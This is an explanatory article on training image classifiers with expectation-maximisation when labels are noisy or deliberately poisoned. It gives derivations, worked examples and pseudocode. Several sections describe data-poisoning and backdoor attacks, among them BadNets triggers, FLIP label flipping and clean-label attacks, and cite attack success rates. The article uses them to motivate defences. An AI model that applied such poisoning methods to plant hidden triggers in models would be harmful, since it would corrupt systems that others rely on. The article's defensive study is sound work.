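# Expectation-maximisation for training classifiers when the clean labels are hidden behind noisy or poisoned data

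## What goes wrong when labels are corrupted, and why treat the true class as hidden?

Expectation-maximisation (EM) fits a statistical model when some of its variables are unobserved. It can train a classifier on partly wrong labels by treating the true class of each training example as an unobserved variable. EM estimates how probable each class is for each example, updates the classifier using those estimates, and repeats both steps with the updated classifier. The wrong labels may be annotators' mistakes, or an attacker may have planted them to make the trained model misbehave when triggered.

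A classifier takes an input $x$, such as a photograph, and returns a probability for each of $K$ classes. Its training set pairs each input with an *observed label* $y$, which may be wrong. The example's true class is its *clean label* $l$, which is hidden during training. The aim is to model $p(l|x)$ well, but the data contain only $x$ and $y$.

### What cross-entropy learns from wrong labels

Training usually means minimising the cross-entropy loss. For each example this is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the observed label. A model that gives "dog" a probability of 0.99 on an image recorded as a dog pays 0.01; one that gives it 0.01 pays 4.6. Write $\hat p(y|x)$ for the model's output. The average loss over the labels that inputs like $x$ receive is

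$$-\sum_{y} p(y|x)\,\log \hat p(y|x),$$

which is smallest when $\hat p(y|x) = p(y|x)$. The clean label appears nowhere in this expression. If annotators record three in ten dog photographs of some kind as cats, the model with the lowest possible loss gives such photographs a 30% chance of being cats. The optimiser has done its job perfectly well there. It has answered a question about $y$, and the user wanted to know about $l$.

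That result assumes unlimited data. With a finite training set, a large network can also memorise individual wrong labels, which can severely reduce its accuracy. In *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025), plain cross-entropy training on BloodMNIST, a set of blood-cell images, reached about 95% accuracy with 20% of the labels corrupted, about 75% with 50% corrupted, and at most 17% with 90% corrupted.

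### Honest errors and deliberate ones

Most wrong labels are unintentional. Labelling by hand is slow and expensive, so dataset builders look for shortcuts. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) lists crowdsourcing, web scraping and rules that assign labels automatically as common ones. In *A Survey on Deep Learning with Noisy Labels*, Cordeiro and Carneiro (2020) repeat an older list of causes. The image may be too poor to judge, an expert may make a mistake, several experts may disagree, or someone may click the wrong button. Their survey also describes Clothing1M, a set of a million images from shopping websites whose labels come from the sellers' text.

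*Label flipping* is deliberate corruption, in which an attacker who controls the labels changes some of them. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards agency NIST (2025) notes that severely reducing a model's overall accuracy this way may take a large share of the data. Several mislabelled examples can be enough to change the model's predictions on a few chosen inputs. Getting access need not be hard either. Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020) point out in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* that ordinary computer security keeps outsiders out, whereas people who build datasets collect material from anonymous sources on the web.

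A *backdoor attack* is harder to detect because the network still behaves normally on ordinary test images. In the standard form, which goes back to the BadNets attack of 2017, the attacker adds a small pattern (the *trigger*) to some training images and changes their labels to a target class. The network learns to associate the trigger with that class, so anyone who later adds the trigger to an input can make the network predict the target class.

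Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, define the *poisoning rate* of such an attack as the number of poisoned examples divided by the size of the training set. The *attack success rate* (ASR) is the share of test inputs carrying the trigger that the model assigns to the attacker's class. A defence should lower the ASR without losing accuracy on clean inputs. It cannot always lower the ASR to zero, because even a model that never saw a poisoned example makes mistakes. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, trained a network on clean labels and found that it still classified 6.1% of dogs with the trigger as cats, but only 0.1% of trucks with the trigger as deer. An ASR of 6% would therefore be about as good as clean training for dogs and cats, but a poor result for trucks and deer.

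Label flipping and backdoor attacks can overlap. Dey and Islam study an attack called FLIP, which installs a backdoor by changing only training labels, so a defender who inspects the training images for odd patches will find none. The attacker chooses label changes that push a network along roughly the same training path as a conventional backdoor would. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training images in ten classes, changing 1,500 labels was enough. The resulting network classified 99.7% of source-class images with the trigger as the target class, and its clean accuracy fell by only about three points.

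In *clean-label attacks*, by contrast, the attacker alters the inputs and leaves their correct labels in place. NIST gives malware detection as a realistic setting, because anyone can submit a file but antivirus tools assign the label. Such attacks typically need more poisoned examples. The method cannot remove this poison by recovering the clean label, because $y$ equals $l$ for every example. It would return the label already on record and leave the input unchanged.

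### Splitting the observed label into two factors

For the other cases there is a natural repair. Rather than ask one network to explain $y$ directly, write the probability of the observed label as a sum over the possible true classes:

$$p(y|x) = \sum_{l=1}^{K} p(y|l,x)\,p(l|x).$$

The second factor, $p(l|x)$, is the classifier, which gives the probability of each true class given the photograph. The first, $p(y|l,x)$, is the *noise model*, which gives the probability of each recorded label given the photograph and its true class. The equation is the law of total probability, so it holds regardless of who corrupted the labels or how. Training fits both factors to the observed labels, after which one keeps the classifier and can discard the noise model.

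Suppose an attacker adds a yellow square to a picture of a dog and labels it "cat". In ordinary training, the network can lower its loss on this example only by raising the probability of "cat", and the yellow square is the easiest evidence to use. If the model has two factors, a classifier for the true class and a noise model for the recorded label, the classifier can keep giving "dog" a high probability while the noise model learns that dogs with yellow squares are labelled as cats, which also lowers the loss.

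Training may not take that second way. If the noise model is set to "every label is correct", the sum reduces to ordinary training, and the classifier still learns the backdoor. Much of the method's difficulty arises because both accounts may fit the observed labels equally well, so choosing the right one requires something beyond the equation.

### Noise that depends on the class, and noise that depends on the input

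The simplest noise model ignores the input. It assumes $p(y|l,x) = p(y|l)$, so that every dog has the same chance of ending up as a cat. This is *class-conditional noise*, and a single table describes it completely. The table is the *transition matrix* $T$, with entry $T[l,y] = P(y|l)$. Here is an invented one for three classes:

| Clean label | Recorded as cat | Recorded as dog | Recorded as truck |
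|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| dog | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 |
| truck | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each row sums to one. Annotators in this example never confuse trucks with anything, and they mistake dogs for cats more often than the reverse. *Symmetric noise*, a simpler case, spreads the errors equally over all the wrong classes. It is a common benchmark but, as Cordeiro and Carneiro say, is unlikely to describe real data.

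We can use the table to work out how ordinary training affects particular images. Suppose a sharp photograph shows a dog with probability 0.9 and a cat with probability 0.1. It is recorded as a dog with probability $0.9 \times 0.7 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.64$, so a network trained on $y$ would still predict "dog", but with too little confidence. If a blurred photograph has probabilities of 0.6 for dog and 0.4 for cat, the same calculation gives 0.46 for dog and 0.54 for cat, so the network predicts "cat". With this table, the prediction flips from dog to cat for every cat-or-dog picture whose dog probability is between a half and two thirds.

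Feng, Zhi and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstructing the Failure of Ideal Noise Correction*, divide inputs in this way, by whether the noise changes their most probable class. They add that much of the earlier theory assumed the true class to be certain given the input. Under that assumption, noise cannot change the most probable class, provided each class keeps its own label more often than it receives any other single label. The harm to accuracy falls on ambiguous images, where the true class is not certain.

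Ambiguous images are also the ones that annotators get wrong, so one fixed table is often too crude. In *instance-dependent noise*, the chance of an error depends on the input as well as the class, so in effect each input has its own matrix $T(x)$. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (Islam, Kristiadi and Milani, 2026) shows a dog photograph at falling levels of contrast. The fur, snout and ears fade until little more than a silhouette remains, which could pass for a black cat. Medical diagnosis is the usual real-world example, since some scans are much harder to read than others.

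Backdoor poisoning is an extreme case of label noise that depends on the image. For an image without the trigger, the matrix has ones on the diagonal, so the label is correct. For an image with the trigger, every row has its one in the column of the attacker's class, so the label is always that class. If the attacker poisons a tenth of the dog images and relabels them as cats, a single averaged matrix would give every dog image a 0.1 chance of being labelled a cat, when the actual chance is 1 for images with the trigger and 0 for the rest.

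For two classes, *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) requires the two error rates at any given input to add up to less than one, so that the observed label still carries some information about the clean one. On an image with the trigger, however, the rates are zero and one, which add up to exactly one, so the label carries no information about the true class. A method can then infer the true class only from the picture and from what the classifier learned from the rest of the data.

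### Why not just throw the suspect labels away?

An alternative is to find the bad examples and delete them, or to delete only their labels and use the images as unlabelled data. Sabolić, Grcić and Šegvić (2025) object in *Seal Your Backdoor with Variational Defense* that the detection rule is a heuristic an attacker can learn to evade, and that each correct label it removes is lost information. Dey and Islam measured this loss. SPECTRE, a strong published defence, cut the ASR of one FLIP attack to about 1% but deleted 20% of every class, when only 3% of the labels were wrong. A simpler check, on image features from a network trained without the labels, deleted only 6% and did better on both clean accuracy and ASR, though about a quarter of the attack survived on three harder class pairs. Better detection also doesn't guarantee a safer model. On two of four pairs, a rival method ranked the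 flipped labels more accurately but left more than twice the attack success.

Treating the class as hidden avoids having to decide whether to keep or delete each example. Every example stays in, and a doubtful one has its weight spread over several classes. The method still relies on assumptions. NIST cites a result that a backdoor cannot be distinguished from a naturally occurring feature of the data without assumptions about the attack. A deletion rule builds its assumption into a score and a threshold, while this method builds it into the noise model and the classifier's initialisation, where it can also be wrong.

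### From incomplete data to poisoned data

Expectation-maximisation (EM) is much older than deep learning. Dempster, Laird and Rubin named it and gave it a common theory in *Maximum Likelihood from Incomplete Data via the EM Algorithm* (1977), while acknowledging that others had proposed it "many times in special circumstances". Their opening example has 197 animals in four categories and a genetic model with one unknown parameter between 0 and 1. The first category, with 125 animals, mixes two kinds that the data do not separate. If we knew how many animals of each kind it contained, estimating the parameter would be simple arithmetic.

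So they start by guessing a parameter value of 0.5, which makes the expected number of the second kind 25 out of 125. Treating that 25 as a real count gives a new estimate of 0.608, which in turn gives a new expected count. After eight rounds, the estimate has settled at 0.6268. Filling in the expected values is the *E-step*, and re-estimating the parameter is the *M-step*. Dempster and colleagues proved that the likelihood (the probability of the observed data under the model) never falls from one round to the next, but this does not guarantee finding the best answer.

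Two years later Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, applied the idea to fallible observers. They wanted to estimate each observer's error rate in patient records without knowing any patient's true response. *Data coding and diagnostic accuracy models*, in the manual for the statistical language Stan, describes the model. Each item has a hidden true category, each category has an overall frequency, and each rater has a table of response probabilities, which is a personal transition matrix. The model has no input $x$ and learns from the pattern of agreement among several raters of the same item.

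A modern training set usually has one label per example, so that source of information is gone. The input has to take its place: a classifier $p(l|x)$ stands where Dawid and Skene had only the overall frequency of each category. Cordeiro and Carneiro's survey already lists work by Goldberger and colleagues that used EM to fit a neural network together with its noise parameters. In 2025 Sabolić and colleagues carried the approach over to backdoors, in a defence called VIBE. They treat the poisoned inputs and their corrupted labels as the observed data and the clean labels as hidden, and they choose the model's parameters $\theta$ to make the observed labels as probable as possible:

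$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln \sum_{l=1}^{K} p_\theta(y^i|l,x^i)\,p_\theta(l|x^i).$$

The inner sum over the unobserved classes is inside the logarithm, so the logarithm does not split into one term for the classifier and another for the noise model.

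## How does the evidence lower bound produce the two alternating steps?

EM avoids the sum inside the logarithm by working with a slightly smaller quantity, the *evidence lower bound* (ELBO), in which the logarithm acts on each class separately. "Evidence" here means the probability of the observed data.

### Moving the logarithm inside the sum

Take a single training example. Choose any probability distribution over the $K$ classes and call it $q(l|x,y)$, or $q(l)$ for short. At this point $q$ is just a guess about the clean label, and the derivation works for every guess. Multiply and divide each term of the sum by it:

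$$\ln p(y|x) = \ln \sum_{l} p(y|l,x)\,p(l|x) = \ln \sum_{l} q(l)\,\frac{p(y|l,x)\,p(l|x)}{q(l)}.$$

The value has not changed, but the sum is now an average of the fraction, with $q$ supplying the weights. The logarithm is a concave function, so the logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms. This is *Jensen's inequality*. For the numbers 1 and 3 with equal weights, the logarithm of the average is $\ln 2 = 0.69$, while the average of the logarithms is 0.55. Here the inequality gives

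$$\ln p(y|x) \;\ge\; \sum_{l} q(l)\,\ln \frac{p(y|l,x)\,p(l|x)}{q(l)}.$$

Splitting the logarithm of the fraction turns the right-hand side into the ELBO in its usual form:

$$\mathcal{L}(q,\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\ln p(y|l,x) + \ln p(l|x)\big] + H(q), \qquad H(q) = -\sum_{l} q(l)\ln q(l).$$

$\mathbb{E}_q$ is the average over classes with weights $q$. $H(q)$ is the entropy of $q$, which is zero when $q$ puts all its weight on one class and largest, at $\ln K$, when $q$ spreads it evenly. If $q$ gives a class no weight, the sum omits that class, and the inequality still holds because the omitted term could only have added to the left-hand side.

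The bound for a whole training set is the sum of the bounds for the individual examples, each with its own $q$. Sabolić and colleagues build their backdoor defence on this sum. In *Probabilistic and Bayesian Machine Learning*, Teh derives the bound for hidden variables of any kind, not only labels, and calls it "free energy", a term from physics.

### How far the bound falls short

Bayes' rule lets us write the product in the numerator as $p(y|l,x)\,p(l|x) = p(l|x,y)\,p(y|x)$. The factor $p(y|x)$ is the same for every class, so it comes out of the average, leaving

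$$\mathcal{L}(q,\theta) = \ln p(y|x) - \sum_{l} q(l)\,\ln\frac{q(l)}{p(l|x,y)}.$$

The sum being subtracted is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* from $q$ to the posterior, written $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p(l|x,y))$. It is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. The ELBO is therefore below the log-likelihood by exactly this divergence, and the bound gets tighter as $q$, the guess about the clean label, gets closer to the posterior.

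People often call $p(l|x,y)$ the "true" posterior, which can mislead because it depends on the current classifier and noise model. If the noise model is wrong, $q$ can equal this posterior, reducing the gap to zero, and still assign the highest probability to the wrong class.

A small example makes the gap concrete. Suppose there are two classes and annotators record the correct one 90% of the time. A photograph has the observed label "cat", but the classifier gives "cat" a probability of only 0.2 and "dog" 0.8. The joint term for cat is $0.9 \times 0.2 = 0.18$ and the one for dog is $0.1 \times 0.8 = 0.08$. They add up to 0.26, so the log-likelihood is $\ln 0.26 = -1.347$. Here is the bound for four choices of $q$:

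| $q$(cat), $q$(dog) | Average log of joint term | Entropy | ELBO | KL gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.692, 0.308 | −1.964 | 0.617 | −1.347 | 0 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | −2.120 | 0.693 | −1.427 | 0.080 |
| 1, 0 | −1.715 | 0 | −1.715 | 0.368 |
| 0, 1 | −2.526 | 0 | −2.526 | 1.179 |

The exact posterior is $0.18/0.26 = 0.692$ for cat and 0.308 for dog, and it makes the bound equal to the log-likelihood. Putting all the probability on cat, the more probable class, gives the highest average log joint, but this choice has zero entropy, so its bound is lower than that of an even split. Without the entropy term, the hard choice would score highest, so changing the weight of that term changes how soft the estimated labels are.

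### The E-step

Now hold the model's parameters $\theta$ fixed and look for the best $q$. The log-likelihood does not depend on $q$, so the only way to raise the bound is to shrink the divergence, and the divergence reaches zero when

$$q(l|x,y) = \frac{p(y|l,x)\,p(l|x)}{\sum_{k} p(y|k,x)\,p(k|x)}.$$

For each example, the E-step multiplies the classifier's probability for each class by the probability that this class would have produced the observed label, then rescales the results to add up to one.

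The exact posterior is harder to compute in some other models with hidden variables. Gunawardana and Byrne (2005), in *Convergence Theorems for Generalized Alternating Minimization Procedures*, discuss Boltzmann machines, which are networks of binary units. Computing the posterior there requires a sum over every combination of hidden units, and thirty units already have more than a billion combinations, so users have to use an approximate $q$. With label noise, the hidden variable is a single class label, so the sum has only $K$ terms, which is a thousand for ImageNet. Methods in this field that use something other than the exact posterior therefore do so by choice.

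The E-step also handles different kinds of imperfect label. Chen, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Imprecise Label Learning*, use one EM objective for wrong labels, missing labels, and examples that come with a list of candidate classes. A candidate list sets $q$ to zero for every class not on it. A missing label leaves $q$ equal to the classifier's own prediction. They then train on the resulting distribution over classes instead of choosing a single corrected label.

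### The M-step

With $q$ fixed, the entropy term no longer matters, because it does not contain $\theta$. Write $q_i(l)$ for the value of $q$ on example $i$. Maximising the bound over $\theta$ then means minimising

$$\underbrace{-\sum_{i}\sum_{l} q_i(l)\,\ln p(l|x^i)}_{\text{classifier}} \;\; \underbrace{-\,\sum_{i}\sum_{l} q_i(l)\,\ln p(y^i|l,x^i)}_{\text{noise model}}.$$

The classifier part is the usual cross-entropy loss, with the distribution $q_i$ as the target instead of the recorded label. The noise-model part fits $p(y|l,x)$ by counting each example once for every class it might belong to, weighted by that class's probability under $q_i$.

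In a classifier with a softmax output (the standard function for turning scores into probabilities), the gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to a class's score is the predicted probability minus the target. For the photograph above, ordinary training uses a target of 1 for "cat", so the gradient is $0.2 - 1 = -0.8$. With the soft target, the gradient is $0.2 - 0.692 = -0.492$. Training on the doubtful label still raises the score for "cat", but the gradient is about three fifths as large.

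Whether the M-step splits into two separate problems depends on whether the classifier and the noise model share parameters. Zhang, Tian and Li (2026), in *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood*, fit a multinomial logistic regression to fixed features and assume class-conditional noise. Their M-step separates completely, with explicit formulas for the class proportions and the transition matrix, and a weighted logistic regression for the classifier that a standard package in R or Python can fit. In the defence by Sabolić and colleagues, the noise model takes the classifier's image features and the vectors that represent the clean classes as inputs, so a gradient step that improves the fit to a corrupted label can also change the classifier. The bound allows this, but the classifier may then learn from more than $q$.

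### Updating the transition matrix

When the noise depends only on the class, the M-step for the noise model has an exact solution. Let

$$N[l,y] = \sum_{i:\,y^i = y} q_i(l)$$

be the expected number of examples whose clean label is $l$ and whose observed label is $y$. The part of the bound that involves row $l$ of $T$ is $\sum_y N[l,y]\ln T[l,y]$, and the row must add up to one. Introduce a Lagrange multiplier $\mu_l$ for that constraint and set the derivative with respect to each entry to zero. The result is $N[l,y]/T[l,y] = \mu_l$ for every $y$, so the entries of the row are proportional to the expected counts:

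$$T[l,y] = \frac{\sum_{i:\,y^i=y} q_i(l)}{\sum_{i} q_i(l)}.$$

The numerator is the expected number of class-$l$ examples with recorded label $y$, and the denominator is the expected number of class-$l$ examples. Zhang and colleagues arrive at the same ratio. *Learning from Crowds by Modeling Common Confusions* (2020) lists a similar procedure for several annotators, with closed-form updates for their error tables and gradient steps for the network. Dempster and colleagues likewise treated an expected count as an observed one in their example with 125 animals.

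Suppose two of four photographs have the observed label "dog", with $q$(dog) equal to 0.95 and 0.85, and the other two have the observed label "cat", with $q$(dog) equal to 0.31 and 0.09. The expected number of dogs is 2.2, of which 0.4 carry the label "cat". The new estimate of $T[\text{dog},\text{cat}]$ is therefore $0.4/2.2 \approx 0.18$, computed without deciding whether either "cat" photograph shows a dog.

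Under this update, any entry of $T$ that starts at exactly zero stays at zero. If $T[\text{dog},\text{cat}]$ is zero, the E-step gives "dog" no weight on any photograph with the label "cat", so the expected count is zero, and so is the next estimate. If someone starts from the identity matrix because they think most labels are correct, the method therefore reduces to ordinary training. $T$ has to start with a positive probability for every kind of error it might need to represent.

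A user may also know something about the noise beforehand, for instance that annotators label each class correctly at least 60% of the time. Zhang and colleagues give a modified update that keeps the diagonal entries above such limits.

### Why exact steps never lower the likelihood

Write $\ell(\theta)$ for the log-likelihood of all the observed labels. One round of EM starts from parameters $\theta_{\text{old}}$, computes $q_{\text{new}}$ in the E-step, and then computes $\theta_{\text{new}}$ in the M-step. Teh proves that the likelihood cannot fall by putting three facts in a row:

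$$\ell(\theta_{\text{old}}) = \mathcal{L}(q_{\text{new}},\theta_{\text{old}}) \le \mathcal{L}(q_{\text{new}},\theta_{\text{new}}) \le \ell(\theta_{\text{new}}).$$

The equality holds because the exact E-step makes the bound equal to the log-likelihood at the current parameters. The next inequality holds because the M-step maximises the bound over $\theta$, so the new parameters give a bound at least as high as the old ones. The last inequality holds because, by Jensen's inequality, the bound never exceeds the log-likelihood for any parameters.

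For the single photograph, the bound and the log-likelihood are both −1.347 after the E-step. Suppose the classifier then raises its probability for "cat" from 0.2 to 0.3, with the noise rates unchanged. The joint terms become 0.27 and 0.07. With $q$ still at (0.692, 0.308), the bound rises to −1.107. The log-likelihood rises to $\ln 0.34 = -1.079$, slightly above the bound, because the old $q$ no longer matches the new posterior.

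But if the photograph really shows a dog, the likelihood went up while the classifier got worse. The theorem is about the probability of the observed labels, and raising that probability improves the classifier only if the model describes the label noise roughly correctly.

The log-likelihood of a set of labels cannot exceed zero, so if it never falls between rounds, it must converge. *Convergence of the EM algorithm via proximal techniques* (2026) points out that the parameters may still drift to infinity while the likelihood converges, or cycle, or settle at a saddle point or a poor local optimum. Zhang and colleagues stop when a round adds less than about $10^{-6}$ to their objective, and they recommend running the algorithm from several starting points.

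### When the M-step is a few gradient steps

A deep network has no exact M-step, since nobody can guarantee finding the best parameters. Approximating one would mean training to convergence on one set of soft targets, recomputing the targets, and training again. An early method by Bekker and Goldberger worked roughly like this, and Hedderich and Klakow (2018) say it is hard to scale to complex networks because it retrains the network in every round. In practice, people take some gradient steps and then recompute the targets.

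The proof uses the M-step only to establish that the bound did not go down, so any M-step that improves the bound is enough. Dempster and colleagues called the version with partial M-steps *generalised EM*. A few full-batch gradient steps with a small enough learning rate qualify. Minibatch gradient descent does not strictly qualify, because a step that raises the bound on 256 examples can lower it on the other 49,744. In practice the bound tends to rise over many minibatch steps, but no theorem guarantees this.

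Other shortcuts are riskier. *Learning From Noisy Labels By Regularized Estimation Of Annotator Confusion* (2019) describes an EM procedure for several annotators that runs a fixed number of minibatch steps in each M-step. Afterwards it updates the overall class frequencies by counting the network's most probable class for each example. The exact update would sum the values of $q$. Counting top predictions discards the uncertainty in $q$ and can lower the bound.

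Keeping $q$ fixed for many training steps does less damage than one might expect. Suppose the E-step updates every $q_i$ at once and the network then trains for a thousand steps on those fixed targets. The bound never exceeds the log-likelihood, and the two are equal right after the update. So if training has raised the bound by the end of the round, the log-likelihood must be at least as high as it was at the update, even if it fell during some of the steps. In the proof, the whole round counts as one long partial M-step.

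Sabolić and colleagues do this in their defence. They train for 30,000 steps of 256 images each and recompute $q$ every 1,000 steps, or about once every five passes through CIFAR-10. Against the BadNets attack, refreshing every 500, 1,000 or 2,000 steps gave 94.4% clean accuracy each time, with an attack success rate between 0.4% and 0.5%. This result covers only one attack on one dataset, and the network started from features it had learned without labels, so its posteriors may have changed little during training. Their E-step also constrains the class proportions and reweights the entropy term, so its $q$ is not the exact posterior and the proof above does not cover it as it stands.

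At the opposite extreme, one can refresh $q$ before every gradient step. Differentiating the log-likelihood of one example directly gives

$$\nabla_\theta \ln \sum_l p(y|l,x)\,p(l|x) = \sum_l p(l|x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\big[\ln p(y|l,x) + \ln p(l|x)\big],$$

and the right-hand side is the gradient of the M-step objective with $q$ set to the current posterior. With a fresh $q$ at every step, then, EM by gradient descent is the same thing as gradient descent on the log-likelihood. Goldberger and Ben-Reuven (2017), in *Training Deep Neural-Networks Using a Noise Adaptation Layer*, took this direct route. They added a softmax layer that converts the clean-label prediction into a prediction of the observed label, and trained everything together on the likelihood that EM would have optimised. No separate E-step is left.

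EM can therefore differ from such a noise layer only in how it treats $q$ or how it solves the M-step. It can hold $q$ fixed for a while, constrain it, or use it to solve for $T$ exactly. Chen and colleagues also train the noise model by gradient, but they add a term that is not in the likelihood. They make a lightly altered copy and a heavily altered copy of each image, and train the network to give the heavily altered copy the posterior that it gave the lightly altered one. If their results differ from those of a plain noise layer, this extra term is a plausible reason.

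### Neal and Hinton's single function

*A View of the EM Algorithm* (Neal and Hinton, 1998) explains these variants. In the older description, the E-step computes an expectation and the M-step maximises it, so they look like different kinds of operation. Neal and Hinton showed that both steps maximise the ELBO $\mathcal{L}(q,\theta)$, the E-step over $q$ and the M-step over $\theta$. Because both steps increase the same function, neither has to reach its maximum before the other begins.

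Neal and Hinton used this to justify *incremental EM*, which recomputes the distribution of only one hidden variable in each E-step. For label noise, this would mean updating $q$ for one example, or one block of examples, and using the stored values for the rest. The transition matrix is easy to maintain this way. The algorithm keeps a table of expected counts $N[l,y]$, subtracts the example's old $q$ from the column for its observed label, adds the new $q$, and recomputes the ratios. The parameters can then improve before a full pass through the dataset is finished, and in Neal and Hinton's test on a mixture model, incremental EM converged faster than standard EM.

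Incremental EM does not guarantee that the log-likelihood itself never falls. The log-likelihood equals the bound plus the gap, so it falls if the gap shrinks by more than the bound rises. This can happen with stored values of $q$, but not with exact E-steps, because they make the gap zero before each M-step begins.

If the stored $q$ for the earlier photograph labelled "cat" is still (0.5, 0.5) from an early round, but training on other images has since raised the classifier's probability for "cat" to 0.8, the joint terms are 0.72 and 0.02. The log-likelihood is $\ln 0.74 = -0.301$, and the bound with the old $q$ is −1.427. An M-step that fits the classifier to this old target moves its probabilities back to (0.5, 0.5). The bound rises to −1.204, as it should, but the log-likelihood drops to $\ln 0.5 = -0.693$.

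Gunawardana and Byrne report that such drops occur in practice. They also note that Neal and Hinton showed that incremental EM never lowers the bound and that a local maximum of the bound is a local maximum of the likelihood, but not that the procedure reaches one. Gunawardana and Byrne give conditions under which it converges to stationary points of the likelihood (points where its slope is zero). One condition is that each M-step has a unique best answer. A neural network with hidden layers fails that condition, because swapping two hidden units along with their connections leaves its outputs unchanged. Their theorem is therefore encouraging for deep classifiers but doesn't guarantee convergence for them.

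Restricting which distributions $q$ may take is a more serious change than updating it late. Gunawardana and Byrne show this with a coin tossed twice, where we are told only that both tosses came out the same. If $\theta$ is the probability of heads, the likelihood is $\theta^2 + (1-\theta)^2$, and the hidden variable is whether the result was two heads or two tails. From $\theta = 0.3$, ordinary EM moves to 0.155 and continues towards 0, where the likelihood is 1. If $q$(two heads) must instead stay between 0.4 and 0.6, the E-step sets it to 0.4, the M-step sets $\theta$ to 0.4, and the procedure stays there. The likelihood has fallen from 0.58 to 0.52, although the bound never fell once the restriction was in force.

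They prove a more general version that covers the usual simplifying restrictions on $q$. Under such a restriction, the procedure stops at a stationary point of the likelihood only in degenerate cases, where the model itself satisfies the restriction. With noisy labels, a restriction that carries true information about the clean labels may well be worth some loss of likelihood, because the goal was never to maximise the likelihood of the corrupted labels. But the restriction then has to be justified by the classifier's accuracy, since the ascent theorem no longer justifies it.

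### The generic algorithm

The pseudocode below assumes class-conditional noise and refreshes $q$ for all examples every $R$ gradient steps. If the noise also depends on the input, the output of a noise model $p(y|l,x)$ replaces `T[l, y_i]`, and adding that model's loss to the classifier's replaces the closed-form update. Setting $R = 1$ and refreshing $q$ only for the current minibatch is close to direct gradient training on the likelihood.

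```
Input:   training pairs (x_i, y_i) for i = 1..N, with K classes
         refresh period R, number of gradient steps S
Start:   initial classifier p(l|x)
         T with a large diagonal, no zero entries, rows summing to 1

for s = 0, 1, ..., S-1:

    if s is a multiple of R:

        # E-step: posterior over the clean label
        for every example i and class l:
            a[i,l] = T[l, y_i] * p(l|x_i)
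        for every example i and class l:
            q[i,l] = a[i,l] / (sum over k of a[i,k])

        # M-step for the noise model: ratio of expected counts
        for every clean class l and observed class y:
            T[l,y] = (sum of q[i,l] over examples with y_i = y)
                     / (sum of q[i,l] over all examples)

    # partial M-step for the classifier: soft-target cross-entropy
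    draw a minibatch B
    loss = - (1/|B|) * sum over i in B and all l of q[i,l] * ln p(l|x_i)
    take one gradient step on loss

Return:  the classifier p(l|x)
```

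## How does the posterior separate the clean label from the observed one?

For each class, the E-step multiplies a number that comes from the picture by a number that comes from the recorded label. To see how the two trade off, compare two classes, $a$ and $b$. Dividing one result by the other cancels the normalising sum and leaves

$$\frac{q(a|x,y)}{q(b|x,y)} = \frac{p(a|x)}{p(b|x)} \times \frac{p(y|a,x)}{p(y|b,x)}.$$

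The left side gives the posterior odds of $a$ against $b$. The first factor on the right is the classifier's odds, computed from the image alone. The second is a likelihood ratio, the rate at which class $a$ receives the label $y$ divided by the rate for class $b$.

### When the classifier outweighs the label

Suppose a photograph has the observed label "dog", and annotators label 80% of dogs and 20% of cats as dogs. The label then favours "dog" by four to one, whatever the picture looks like. If the classifier gives "cat" a probability of 0.9, its odds are 9 to 1 for cat. Dividing by four leaves 2.25 to 1, a posterior of 0.69 for cat, so cat is still more likely than dog despite the label. If the classifier gives "cat" only 0.7, its odds are 2.33 to 1 and the posterior odds are 0.58 to 1. The posterior for cat is then 0.37, so dog is more likely.

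The two sides balance when the classifier's odds are exactly 4 to 1, a probability of 0.8. For any two-class noise rates, the classifier overrules a "dog" label when

$$p(\text{cat}|x) > \frac{P(\text{dog}|\text{dog})}{P(\text{dog}|\text{dog}) + P(\text{dog}|\text{cat})}.$$

The threshold equals the annotators' accuracy here only because the two rates add up to one. If annotators mistook just 5% of cats for dogs, the threshold would be $0.8/0.85 = 0.94$. Extra classes also raise it. With ten classes and 20% symmetric noise, each particular mistake has a probability of only about 2.2%, so the likelihood ratio in favour of the recorded class is 36. The labels are wrong as often as before, but the classifier must now give another class odds of more than 36 to 1 over the recorded one before the posterior favours that class.

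### Where the classifier gets evidence of its own

This reasoning assumes that the classifier provides information about the clean label that the observed label doesn't. But the classifier was trained on the same observed labels, so the source of its 0.9 needs explaining.

The classifier's initial 0.9 probability of "cat" can't have come from this photograph. Suppose training could set the probability $p$ of "cat" for this image without affecting any other. The probability of the observed label "dog" would be $0.2p + 0.8(1-p) = 0.8 - 0.6p$, which is largest at $p = 0$. EM approaches $p = 0$ by counting the same label repeatedly. Each E-step divides the odds of "cat" by four, and each M-step, if it fits the target exactly, sets the classifier's probability to the result. Starting from 0.9, the probability of "cat" falls to 0.69, 0.36, 0.12 and then 0.03.

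Feng and colleagues analyse a whole training set of this kind, where each distinct input has one label and the network can fit each input separately. Training then splits into a separate problem for each example, and each prediction ends up putting all its probability on the class most likely to have produced the recorded label. With noise like that in the example, that class is the recorded label.

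The independent evidence comes from other photographs. Take 100 cats that look so alike that the classifier has to give them all the same $p$. Annotators recorded 80 of them as cats and 20 as dogs, and the noise rates are 0.8 and 0.2 in both directions. The probability that a photograph in this cluster has the label "cat" is $0.8p + 0.2(1-p) = 0.2 + 0.6p$, so the log-likelihood is

$$80\ln(0.2 + 0.6p) + 20\ln(0.8 - 0.6p).$$

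Setting the derivative to zero gives $0.2 + 0.6p = 0.8$, so the maximum-likelihood estimate is $p = 1$. Ordinary cross-entropy training on the same cluster would converge to 0.8. Because the model includes the noise rates, it can attribute all 20 "dog" labels to annotators' mistakes.

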